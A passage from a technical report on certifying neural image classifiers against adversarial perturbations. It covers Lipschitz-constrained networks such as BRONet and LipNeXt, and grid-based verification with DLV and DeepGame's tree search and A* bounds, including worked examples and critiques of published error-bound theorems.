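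ReLUs are allowed in such networks but work poorly, because they set every negative input to zero. Many designs instead use MaxMin, which sorts pairs of numbers into the larger and the smaller.

The main difficulty is keeping the matrices orthogonal during training, since ordinary training changes each weight freely. Brau and colleagues divide the solutions into three groups, according to where each one imposes the constraint.

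Parseval networks (2017) are trained with a penalty that keeps each weight matrix W close to orthogonal by growing as WᵀW departs from the identity matrix. This method is simple, but the matrices end up only approximately orthogonal, so the Lipschitz constant may exceed 1.

**Parameterisation.** Here the training program adjusts a matrix of free parameters, and a fixed formula turns it into an orthogonal one. In BRONet, the network of Lai and colleagues, the formula is

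W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and V holds the free parameters. The result reverses the part of the input that lies in the directions given by V's columns and leaves the rest alone. If V is the single column (1, 1), for example, W turns (3, 4) into (−4, −3), and both have length 5. For convolutional layers, BRONet applies the formula separately to each spatial frequency of the image. Some earlier formulas relied on repeated approximation, and Lai and colleagues found that one of them could lose orthogonality during training. The BRONet formula needs no such approximation.

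**Optimisation on the manifold.** The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices, and the training program can move along it. In two dimensions, this means changing the angle of a rotation instead of the four entries of its matrix independently. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train their network this way. At each step, the program discards the part of the update that points off the surface, then follows the surface in the remaining direction. An exact step takes a lot of computation, so they use an approximation that is accurate for small steps. After each pass through the training data, they replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

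No comparable procedure exists for convolutional layers, so LipNeXt doesn't use them. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel (one of the grids of numbers that a layer processes) preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. This assumes that the image wraps around at its edges. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

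### Training for larger margins

A Lipschitz constant of 1 produces useful radii only if the margins are large enough. A network that gives all classes nearly equal scores has a small constant, but its margins are close to zero. Training therefore has to enlarge the margins while keeping the constant fixed or small.

Tsuzuku and colleagues do this by adding √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class during training, where c is the radius they want to certify. The training objective then favours networks in which the correct class leads by at least that much. On the small network described above, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, which is more than the median distance at which DeepFool had found adversarial examples for the ordinary version. The product of the layers' norms fell from 40 times the smallest valid constant to about 1.4 times, because training had made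 the layers fit the bound better.

This training reduces ordinary accuracy. On a larger network for photographs of house numbers, it fell from 98.3% to 96.4%, although accuracy under an attack of L2 size 0.5 rose from 21% to 55%. If c is too large, the best solution is a network that gives every input the same scores.

Later training objectives are designed to distribute the margins better. A network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot separate all the training images by a wide margin, and Lai and colleagues argue that increasing already large margins is wasteful. Their "logit annealing" loss reduces an image's influence as its margin grows, which leaves more capacity for other images. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart to CIFAR-10, this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284.

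### Results on standard datasets

The table shows results for BRONet, from Lai and colleagues, and LipNeXt, from Hu and colleagues. Certified accuracy is measured at L2 radii of 36/255 (0.14), 72/255 (0.28) and 108/255 (0.42), and all accuracies are percentages.

| Dataset | Network (parameters) | Generated images | Ordinary accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (68 million) | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
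| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (68 million) | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (256 million) | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (512 million) | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet (68 million) | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt (512 million) | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet | BRONet (86 million) | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
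| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2 billion) | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | not reported | not reported |

These radii are small. An L2 distance of 36/255 means changing one colour value by 36 brightness steps, or 1,296 values by one step each. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change within the common L-infinity limit of 8/255 can have an L2 size four times the largest radius in the table.

Lipschitz networks still have considerably lower ordinary accuracy than unconstrained networks, especially on ImageNet, where the best unconstrained networks reach about 90%. Training for larger radii lowers it further. When Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt for an L2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, its ordinary accuracy was 41.0% instead of 57.0%. Its certified accuracy at that radius was 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. Some networks also trade accuracy at small radii for accuracy at large ones. Without generated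 images, an older design called AOL certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 108/255, more than either network in the table under the same condition, but its ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%.

The generated images come from diffusion models, which produce new images resembling their training data. Adding 4 million of them to the CIFAR-10 training set raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 percentage points at 36/255 and by 12 points at 108/255. The gain on ImageNet from 2 million generated images was smaller, about 3 points at 36/255. More data also helps larger networks. Without it, LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising as the network grew, but its certified accuracy began to fall, a sign that it was fitting the training images too closely. According to Brau and colleagues, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training images, so each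 doubling of the data adds about the same number of points.

Because these certificates take little compute, they are most useful when an image needs many of them. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built a 1-Lipschitz network that assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of a street scene. Each pixel has its own certified radius. To flip several pixels at once, a change to the image must have a squared L2 size at least equal to the sum of their squared radii. If the three least robust pixels have radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, a change of size 0.5 can flip at most two pixels, since 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5². Sorting the pixels by radius and adding up the squares, smallest first, therefore gives an upper limit on how many pixels a change of a given size can flip. For images of 1024×1024 pixels, this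 took less than a tenth of a second, about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing.

### The obstacle of attention layers

This approach does not apply to transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, because their standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant. An attention layer processes a list of tokens, which for an image are usually small patches. It replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens (after a linear transformation). The weights depend on products between tokens, so the input affects both the weights and the values being averaged.

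A layer with two tokens, p and q, each a single number, is enough to show the problem. Let the weights for the first output be proportional to e^(p·p) and e^(p·q), so that the output is

(p·e^(p·p) + q·e^(p·q)) / (e^(p·p) + e^(p·q)).

At p = 0 both weights are one half, and the slope of the output with respect to p is 1/2 + q²/4. For q = 10 the slope is 25.5, and for q = 100 it is 2,500.5. The slope grows without limit as q grows, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for every q. If the tokens are bounded, a constant exists, but it grows quickly with the bound. Multiplying such constants over many layers makes the certified radius almost zero.

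Researchers have tried replacing the products. One version uses the squared distance between tokens, which gives the layer a Lipschitz constant, but this constant increases with the number of tokens. Another, LipsFormer, uses a measure of the angle between tokens and also replaces other parts of the transformer. These changes have mainly made training more stable. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows its general layout from transformer-era designs, but it uses shifts instead of attention to combine information from different parts of the image.

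## From a finite grid of inputs to a guarantee

A norm ball contains infinitely many inputs, and a program can run the network on only finitely many of them. A Lipschitz constant helps cover the inputs in between by limiting how much the network's outputs can change. Wu and colleagues use one to approximate the MSR from a grid of evenly spaced inputs. Their theorem bounds the error by half the diagonal of a grid cell, but it requires a condition that almost never holds when the ball contains an adversarial example. With a slightly different argument, a grid can still certify radii close to the MSR.

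### DLV, the layer-by-layer precursor

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, had already built DLV (Deep Learning Verification), a program that searches a region in fixed steps. DLV starts at the input, changes some of the input's numbers by set amounts, and repeats from each new point until it has tried every combination of these changes within the region.

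Even if every point that DLV tries has the original class, the class could still change between neighbouring points. Huang and colleagues call a step "minimal" if every input between its two ends has the same class as at least one end. They prove that an exhaustive search with minimal steps settles whether the region is safe, but acknowledge that computing minimal steps is impractical.

In one of their examples, a small network classifies points in a plane as above or below a curve. Around the point (3.59, 1.11), DLV took steps of 1 in each direction, which gave nine points. All nine had the same class, although the region contained points of both classes.

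DLV addresses this by repeating the search inside the network. It treats the outputs of the first hidden layer as a new input, and a solver chooses steps there that are fine enough to trace each step in the previous layer. In the example, changing two of the layer's 20 outputs revealed the second class. In larger networks, exact tracing led to very small steps and too much computation, so Huang and colleagues used approximate tracing instead. They also limited how many outputs could change, allowing at most 150 of the first layer's 21,632 on MNIST. With a limit of 40, DLV could search every layer and report an image as safe. This result is weaker than a certified radius, because nobody has shown that the steps are minimal.

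Huang and colleagues justify fixed steps by noting that image files store brightness in whole numbers. This is a good argument for steps of 1/255, because a grid that fine contains every image a file can hold. A complete search of the grid would therefore give an exact answer for image files without any assumption about the network. The argument is weaker if software resizes the image before classifying it, as with GTSRB signs, because resizing can produce values between the steps.

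With coarser steps, a guarantee requires ruling out changes of class between the grid points. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* reports that later work did this with a Lipschitz constant.

### The grid problem and its error bound

For a grid step τ and a search radius d, the grid consists of all inputs within d of x that differ from x by a whole multiple of τ in every coordinate. Wu and colleagues define the finite maximum safe radius (FMSR) as the distance from x to the nearest grid point that the network classifies differently from x. If there is no such point, they set the FMSR to d^ε, as they do for the MSR.

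The FMSR is at least as large as the MSR, because the MSR is defined over all adversarial examples and the FMSR only over those on the grid.

The following proof uses h, half the diagonal of a grid cell, to bound how far the FMSR can exceed the MSR. The value of h is ½√n·τ in L2, ½n·τ in L1 and ½τ in L-infinity.

1. Every input lies within h of a grid point. To find one, round each number's difference from x to the nearest multiple of τ. No number moves by more than τ/2, so the whole input moves by at most h.
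2. Let x* be the nearest adversarial example and g the grid point that results from rounding it. Assume for now that g, like x*, has a different class from x.
3. The distance from x to g is at most the distance from x to x* plus the distance from x* to g, which is at most MSR + h. Since g is a grid point in a different class, the FMSR is no larger than this.

Together, the two halves give

FMSR − h ≤ MSR ≤ FMSR.

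The assumption in step 2 needs support, because x* could lie in a narrow pocket between correctly classified grid points. Wu and colleagues exclude this by applying the Lipschitz certificate at every grid point. Their condition is

h ≤ margin(g) / S for every grid point g in the ball,

where S is the largest sum of the Lipschitz constant of g's class and that of another class. The right-hand side is a certified radius at g, so g and x*, which are at most h apart, must share a class.

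The proof needs a small correction at the edge of the ball, because rounding an input there can give a grid point outside the ball. In one dimension with τ = 1 and d = 0.9, the only grid point in the ball is x itself, and inputs between 0.5 and 0.9 away from x are too far from it for the proof to cover. Extending the grid outwards by h fixes this.

*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) gave an earlier version of the theorem that used L1 balls of radius τ/2 around the grid points. These balls leave gaps when the input has two or more dimensions. For example, the centre of a square cell with side τ is at an L1 distance of τ from every corner. Wu and colleagues fixed this by using half the cell's diagonal as the radius.

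### The size of the error and of the grid

In L-infinity the error bound is τ/2 for an image of any size. In L2 it grows with the square root of n, so larger images need finer grids for the same accuracy. The table counts only the grid points within one step of x in each coordinate, and ignores the requirement that values stay between 0 and 1.

| Images | n | L2 error bound | τ for an L2 error of 0.1, in brightness steps | Grid points within one step (3^n) |
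|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 14τ | 1.8 | about 10^374 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 27.7τ | 0.9 | about 10^1466 |
| GTSRB at 48×48 | 6,912 | 41.6τ | 0.6 | about 10^3298 |
| ImageNet at 224×224 | 150,528 | 194τ | 0.13 | about 10^71,820 |

With τ = 0.1, the error bound for a traffic sign is an L2 distance of about 4.2. The altered "go right or straight" sign was only 0.88 from the original, so this grid is too coarse to provide useful information about it.

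If the grid extends m steps in each direction, an L-infinity ball contains (2m + 1)^n grid points. Wu and colleagues describe the computing time as polynomial in d/τ and exponential in n. This is correct for a fixed image size, but the polynomial has degree n. For MNIST, where n = 784, halving a small step τ therefore multiplies the number of grid points by about 2^784.

L2 balls contain fewer grid points, but still far too many to check one by one. On MNIST, the lower bound FMSR − 14τ is positive only if the nearest adversarial grid point is more than 14τ away, so the search has to cover at least that distance. Changing 196 pixels by one step each gives an L2 distance of 14τ, and there are more than 10^248 ways to do this if each pixel can go up or down.

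A larger Lipschitz constant also requires a smaller τ, and therefore more grid points. Doubling the constant halves the largest permitted step, which multiplies the number of grid points by about 2^n. Wu and colleagues wrote that the number of grid points is inversely proportional to the constant. The doctoral thesis *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, 2020) corrects this to "proportional", but the growth is much steeper than that.

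### Why the condition fails at a class boundary

The theorem has a more fundamental problem than the size of the grid. The following analysis is original to this report and uses only the Lipschitz inequality behind the theorem.

Suppose a boundary between classes passes through the ball, and let b be a point on it. The nearest grid point g is at most h away. At b, the class of g no longer has a lead, so the margin must fall to zero somewhere on the way from g to b. It falls by at most S per unit of distance, and therefore

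margin(g) ≤ S · (distance from g to b) ≤ S·h.

But the condition requires a margin of at least S·h at every grid point. Both can be true only if the margin at the grid point nearest b is exactly S·h. In that case, b is exactly h from that point, and the margin falls at the maximum rate all the way to b.

In L1 and L2, only the centres of cells are that far from every grid point. With two or more inputs, a boundary between classes cannot consist of isolated points, so any such boundary violates the condition. In L-infinity, the boundary would have to run exactly midway between grid points everywhere to satisfy the condition. In practice, the condition holds only if the ball contains no adversarial examples. The theorem can then prove the ball safe, but it can't measure an MSR inside it.

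For example, suppose the input is a single number t, with x at t = 0, and class A leads class B by 1 − t. The lead changes by 1 per unit of t, so we can take S = 1. The predicted class changes from A to B at t = 1, so the MSR is 1.

| τ | Grid points next to the boundary | Their margins | Required margin (τ/2) | FMSR | FMSR − MSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
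| 0.3 | 0.9 and 1.2 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.9 and 1.05 | 0.1 and 0.05 | 0.075 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

With τ = 0.4, the boundary happens to lie midway between two grid points, so the condition holds with equality and the error is exactly τ/2. With τ = 0.3, the condition fails, and the error of 0.2 exceeds the bound of τ/2. With τ = 0.15, the condition fails, although the error is within the bound. A finer grid does not generally make the condition hold, because the required margin and the distance from the boundary to the nearest grid point shrink together.

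The condition holds here only if S is exactly 1 and the step is 2 divided by an odd number. If the analyst knows only that S is at most 1.1, the required margin is 0.55τ. No step then works, because some grid point always lies within 0.5τ of the boundary and has a margin of at most 0.5τ. Yet Wu and colleagues explicitly allow Lipschitz constants that are larger than necessary, as those of real networks nearly always are.

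Other versions of the theorem have the same difficulty. Wicker and colleagues require τ to be at most 2ℓ/ħ, where ħ is a Lipschitz constant and ℓ is the smallest difference in confidence between any two inputs of different classes, measured on the class of the first. Two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary can be arbitrarily close, so ℓ is zero and no positive τ meets the requirement. They suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, but these are usually much further apart, so the estimate will be too large.

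Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, apply the same error bound to changes in the apparent motion between video frames. They choose τ from the margin at the original input only, a condition that is easy to meet but does not justify the bound. For example, if S = 1 and the lead at t = 0 is 1, their rule allows τ = 1. Suppose the lead then falls linearly to 0.3 at t = 1, falls linearly to −0.2 at t = 1.5, and returns to 0.3 at t = 2, where it stays. The class first changes at t = 1.3, but every grid point keeps its class, so the search finds no adversarial example at any distance.

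The 2020 thesis and Huang's lecture slides, *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, both restate the theorem with the original condition. Neither covers what happens at a boundary. Wu says the method's key limitation is that it needs a known Lipschitz constant.

### What a grid can still certify

A grid can certify any radius r strictly below the MSR if τ is small enough. A tie between classes counts as a change of class, so the lead of x's class is positive throughout the ball of radius r, and its minimum there is m > 0. Any τ that makes h less than m/(2S) is small enough.

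Every input in the ball has a grid point within h. The lead at that grid point is at least m − S·h, which is more than S·h, so its certified radius is more than h. The Lipschitz balls around these grid points therefore overlap and cover the whole ball of radius r. (If a grid point has pixel values below 0 or above 1, moving them to the nearest limit takes it no further from any possible image.)

In practice m is unknown, so a program would start with a coarse grid and refine it until the Lipschitz balls cover the chosen radius. If the analyst in the one-dimensional example knows only that S is at most 2, the certificate at x alone gives a radius of 0.5. With τ = 0.2, the grid points at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have certified radii of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their balls overlap and reach t = 0.9. The lead is larger on the other side of x, so the combined certified radius is 0.9. Reducing τ to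 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

The shortfall depends on how quickly the lead grows with distance from the boundary. If the lead at every input at distance r from x is at least a·(MSR − r), the grid certifies a radius of at least

MSR − (1 + S/a)·h.

This bound replaces the theorem's h with a larger error that depends on how loose the Lipschitz constant is. If S is 40 times a, the error can be as large as 41h, which is 574τ for MNIST in L2.

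The FMSR remains an upper bound on the MSR and approaches it as τ shrinks. Because the scores are continuous, any input where another class scores strictly highest has a small neighbourhood of the same class, and a fine enough grid will have a point in it. But that neighbourhood can be arbitrarily small, so we can't tell from τ alone how close the FMSR is to the MSR.

### Rounding the inputs instead

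Another solution is to change the classifier so that the grid represents it exactly. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) adds a layer that rounds each input to the nearest grid point before the network runs. Every input in a cell then gets the same class as the cell's grid point. The error bound of h holds for this rounded classifier without a Lipschitz constant or any condition on the margins.

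They tested the method on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The grid had 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points, and running the larger of two networks on all of them took 0.87 seconds. Checking one safety rule, which applied to only 60 of these points, took 0.002 seconds. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal computation, took 171 seconds to check the same rule on the original network. Running the actual program on every grid point also avoids the small arithmetic errors that can make a verifier's answer wrong.

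Jia and Rinard recommend rounding only for networks with few inputs, where the grid is small enough to check in full. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extends the approach from single decisions to sequences of decisions. It rounds the state of the aircraft and works backwards from unsafe states, which reduces the number of cells to check.

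## Searching the grid as a two-player game

Even a coarse grid holds far too many images to check them all, so a program has to choose which ones to check first. Wu and colleagues built DeepGame, a tool that treats this search as a game between two players. It computes an upper and a lower bound on the FMSR, the distance to the nearest adversarial grid point, and can keep tightening both as it runs.

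### The rules

Before play starts, the program divides the image into parts, called features, so that every pixel value belongs to exactly one of them. Player I picks a feature. Player II picks one pixel value in that feature and raises or lowers it by the grid step τ. They take turns until the image becomes adversarial or its distance from the original exceeds a limit d. The game's result is the final distance. Wicker and colleagues had introduced a similar game in 2017 with an additional player representing nature. DeepGame leaves out that player.

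For the maximum safe radius, both players try to minimise the final distance, so they are in effect one player and the game is a shortest-path search. It starts at the original image and moves to a neighbouring grid point each round, with the goal of reaching the nearest adversarial one. Wu proves in the 2020 thesis that the result under best play is the FMSR, and that the best choice in each position depends only on the current image.

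Dividing the input into features only organises the search. It does not affect this result, because the players can change any number by first picking its feature. An MNIST digit allows up to 1,568 moves, one up and one down for each of 784 pixels. With ten features of equal size, the program first chooses among 10 features and then among about 157 moves.

The game tree is even larger than the grid, because many sequences of moves can lead to the same image. For example, ten changes to ten different pixels can be made in 3,628,800 different orders. Wu estimates the tree's size at roughly 1000^20, or 10^60, for small images such as MNIST digits, and 50,000^100, or about 10^470, for ImageNet photographs. DeepGame therefore explores only part of the tree, using one method for the upper bound and another for the lower.

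### Upper bounds from Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, evaluates a move by playing random games from it. It keeps a partial tree of positions, and each round of the search has four steps.

1. **Selection.** Starting from the original image, the program moves down the tree until it reaches a position whose moves it has not yet added.
2. **Expansion.** It adds all the positions that one move can reach from there.
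3. **Simulation.** From each new position, it plays random moves until the game ends.
4. **Backpropagation.** It passes the final distance back up to the original image. Every position on the way adds the distance to its running total and one to its count of visits, and keeps a record of the best adversarial example found below it.

During selection, the program chooses among the available moves at random, with probabilities proportional to the weight

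d·n/r + √(2·ln N / n).

Here n is the number of visits to the position the move leads to, r is the total of the distances recorded there, and N is the number of visits to the position before the move. Since r/n is the average distance, the first term favours moves that have led to nearby adversarial examples. The second term favours moves the program has rarely tried.

Suppose an image has two pixels, each a feature with a value of 0.5. The grid step is 0.1, the distance is L1, and d is 1. There are two classes, and class A leads by 0.55. Brightening the left pixel by one step lowers the lead by 0.1, and brightening the right pixel by one step lowers it by 0.2. Darkening either pixel by one step raises the lead by the same amount that brightening that pixel lowers it.

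For brevity, this example treats the two players' choices as a single move, so there are four possible moves from the original image. Suppose the program brightens the right pixel and then, choosing at random, brightens the left, the right and the left again. The lead falls to 0.35, then 0.25, 0.05 and −0.05, so the game ends with an adversarial example at a distance of 0.4. That distance is already an upper bound on the MSR. Suppose random games after the other three first moves end at distances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The weights are then about 4.17 for brightening the right pixel and 3.67, 3.67 and 3.33 for the others.

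The program therefore chooses the most promising move with a probability of only 28%. This preference strengthens as results accumulate. Eventually, the program plays a game in which it brightens the right pixel three times and ends at a distance of 0.3, which is the FMSR.

The upper bound never gets worse, because the program always keeps the closest adversarial example it has found. The bound is certain to reach the FMSR once the program has explored the whole tree, but that would take far too long for a real image. Wu suggests stopping after a fixed time, or after a fixed number of rounds without improvement. If a game ends by crossing the limit d, the program has not found an adversarial example in that game, so the game's distance doesn't show how far away the nearest one is.

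### Lower bounds from A*

A* is a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. It keeps a list of positions that it has reached but not yet expanded. For each one, it estimates the length of the shortest path through it. The estimate is the distance covered so far plus a guess, called the heuristic, at the distance remaining. A* expands the position with the smallest estimate. If the heuristic never overestimates, the smallest estimate on the list is a lower bound on the length of the shortest path.

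DeepGame's heuristic for an image x′ is

margin(x′) / S,

where S is again the largest sum of the Lipschitz constants of the predicted class and another class. This is simply the Lipschitz certificate at x′. The class cannot change within that distance of x′, so the heuristic never exceeds the distance from x′ to an adversarial example.

In the two-pixel example, the lead changes by at most 2 per unit of L1 distance. Suppose the analyst knows only that S is at most 2.5. The table lists the images that A* reaches, leaving out moves that undo earlier ones. A positive number of steps brightens a pixel, and a negative number darkens it.

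| Expanded image (left, right) | New images | Distance | Lead | Heuristic | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| (0, 0) | (0, +1) | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| | (+1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| | (−1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| | (0, −1) | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| (0, +1) | (0, +2) | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| | (+1, +1) | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
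| | (−1, +1) | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| (0, +2) | (0, +3) | 0.3 | −0.05 | adversarial | 0.30 |
| | (+1, +2) | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| | (−1, +2) | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| (+1, 0) | (+2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| | (+1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The smallest estimate on the list rises from 0.22 to 0.24, 0.26, 0.28 and then 0.30. At that point no unexpanded image has an estimate below 0.30, and (0, +3) is an adversarial example at that distance, so the FMSR is 0.30.

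The MSR is 0.55/2 = 0.275, because brightening the right pixel by 0.275 removes the lead. The A* bound applies only to grid points, so a certificate for all images requires subtracting the grid error of 0.1. That leaves 0.2, less than the 0.22 certified using the Lipschitz constant at the original image before the search began.

### A problem with L2 distances

The heuristic is a lower bound on the distance from the current image to an adversarial example, but the players' result is the distance from the original image. In L1, the distance from the original to the current image and the distance from there to the adversarial example add up exactly to the total, provided that no move undoes another, but in L2 their sum can exceed the total. Suppose the program brightens one pixel by 0.1, and brightening a second pixel by 0.1 would then change the class. The adversarial example is √(0.1² + 0.1²)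 ≈ 0.14 from the original, but the estimate can be as high as 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so a lower bound based on such estimates may be too large.

Using √(g² + h²) as the estimate fixes this, where g is the L2 distance covered so far and h is the heuristic. The estimate never exceeds the final distance as long as no move undoes an earlier one, because when a pixel changes by a and then by a further b in the same direction, the square of the total change, (a + b)², is at least a² + b².

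Wu's rule for reporting the lower bound has a related problem. The program reports the distance of the deepest fully explored level of the tree, on the assumption that all images on a level are equally far from the original. That is true in L1 if no move undoes another, but in L2 two steps give a distance of 2τ on a single pixel and 1.41τ on two different pixels. After k complete levels without an adversarial example, the nearest one on the grid could be as close as √(k + 1)·τ in L2.

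### The run on an MNIST digit

Wu and colleagues ran both methods on an MNIST test image (number 67), which their network correctly classified as a 4. After a few iterations, the upper bound was an L2 distance of 2.84, more than 200 times the lower bound of 0.012. A change of 2.84 is about equal to turning eight pixels from black to white, while 0.012 is about three brightness steps in a single pixel.

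Each iteration of the tree search took minutes. Iterations of A* also took minutes at first, but could take hours once the tree had grown. To test the effect of the number of pixels, Wu divided the same image into ten features and let between two and ten of them change, always with 10 iterations of tree search and 1,000 of A*. The gap between the bounds widened as more features could change. Letting more pixels change adds moves at each position, so a fixed number of iterations covers a smaller share of the tree.

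Wu and colleagues describe the ball of radius 0.012 as absolutely safe, but A* gives a lower bound on the FMSR. The guaranteed safe radius is that bound minus the grid error, which is 14τ for MNIST in L2. They do not state τ for this run. For the guaranteed radius to be positive, τ would have to be below 0.00086, less than a quarter of a brightness step, and the program would have had to rule out every grid point within a distance of 14τ from the image.

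Whatever the value of τ, a search of this length cannot certify a radius larger than r, the one the Lipschitz constant gives at the original image. Each step adds τ to the distance and raises the heuristic by at most τ, so any image two steps away has an estimate of at most r + 4τ. An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and A* must expand an image for each pair before its smallest estimate can exceed r + 4τ. At one minute per iteration, that would take seven months. Until then, subtracting 14τ from the smallest estimate leaves less than r.

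Whether 0.012 is a valid certified radius therefore depends on where it comes from. If it is the Lipschitz certificate at the original image, it is valid without any subtraction, but the search contributed nothing to it. If it is the distance of a completed level of the tree, as Wu's rule implies, the subtraction leaves no certified radius. The upper bound of 2.84 does not have this problem because it comes from an actual adversarial example.

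### Feature robustness

The two players become opponents if Player I tries to make the final distance as large as possible. Player I then looks for the part of the image in which changes do the least harm, while Player II still looks for the nearest adversarial example. The resulting distance is the feature robustness. It equals the largest of the maximum safe radii found when changes are confined to one feature at a time.

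Wu illustrates this with a picture divided into four features (sky, trees, a cat and grass), measuring distance by the number of changed pixels (the L0 distance). When only one feature is altered, changing the class takes three pixels in the sky, four in the trees, three in the cat or five in the grass. The feature robustness is the largest of these counts, 5. The MSR is only 2, because changing two pixels in different features is enough.

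The image is safe from an attacker who can change at most four pixels, all of them in the grass. With seven changes, no feature is safe. Even if each feature on its own withstands two changes, the image as a whole may not, since the two changes may be in different features. A real attacker would have no reason to stay on the grass, so feature robustness is a better measure of which parts of a picture influence the network than of the network's security. Wu considered it because some well-trained networks treat background pixels as more important than the object itself.

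If Player II may change only one pixel per turn, Player I can increase the number of changes needed by switching features between turns. Suppose an image has two features of two pixels each, and the class changes once both pixels in either feature have changed. Two changes are enough if both are in the same feature. But if Player I offers the first feature and then the second, each has only one changed pixel after two turns, and a third change is needed. Wu's formal definition of feature robustness avoids this by letting Player II change several pixels in a feature at once.

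For the lower bound, DeepGame uses alpha-beta pruning, a method best known from chess programs. It tracks alpha, the largest distance that Player I can already guarantee, and beta, the smallest distance that Player II has found in the feature under examination. Once beta is no larger than alpha, the rest of that feature cannot affect the result, so the program skips it.

In the picture with the cat, suppose the program examines the trees first and finds that they need four changes, so alpha is 4. It can then stop searching the sky as soon as it finds an adversarial example there with four or fewer changes, without looking for the three-pixel example. The same applies to the cat. No combination of four changes to the grass alters the classification, so alpha rises to 5. Pruning saves no work on the most robust feature, because the program has to rule out every smaller change there.

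Wu tested both bounds on a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, which the program divided into ten features. Each round of tree search looks for closer adversarial examples in every feature, and the largest of the ten distances is the upper bound on the feature robustness. This L2 distance was 2.38 after the first round (in feature 4), 1.94 after the second (feature 8) and 1.75 after the third (feature 9). Every feature therefore contains an adversarial example at any distance above 1.75. In each of the first three features, changing a single number was enough to cause an error.

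The lower bound after three rounds was about 0.5 (Wu gives 0.48 for the image in one place and 0.56 for feature 4 in another). The bound also applies only to grid points, but the grid error is smaller when changes are confined to one feature. With ten features of about 307 numbers each, the error is 8.8τ in L2, compared with 27.7τ for the whole image.

### Choosing the features

Wu and colleagues mainly use two methods to divide an image into features, or groups of pixels. One runs the network to produce a saliency map, which records how strongly each pixel affects the output. The program then ranks the pixels by this effect and splits the ranking into features, with the most influential pixels in feature 1. In the picture of the ship, the most influential features roughly traced its silhouette.

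The other method uses SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), an older computer vision algorithm that needs only the picture. SIFT finds distinctive spots that remain recognisable when the picture is shifted, enlarged or rotated, and the method uses these spots to divide the picture into features. Another option is to group neighbouring pixels of similar colour into "superpixels".

How the image is divided into features affects only the speed of the search for the maximum safe radius (MSR), but it also affects the value of feature robustness. If the whole image is one feature, feature robustness equals the MSR. Splitting a feature cannot lower feature robustness, because confining changes to a smaller area leaves fewer possible adversarial examples. If each pixel is its own feature, there may be no adversarial example that changes only one feature. Two networks' feature robustness values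 are therefore comparable only if both come from the same division of the same image. Saliency maps do not ensure this, because each network has its own.

### Video and text

Wu and Kwiatkowska adapted the game to video. Player I picks an optical flow, which describes how each point in the picture appears to move from one frame to the next, and Player II changes one number in it by τ. For the upper bound, a search that follows the network's gradient replaces Monte Carlo tree search. The lower bound still comes from A*, but the heuristic value is the width of a grid cell for every position. Adding this constant does not change the order of the estimates, so A* examines the nearest positions first.

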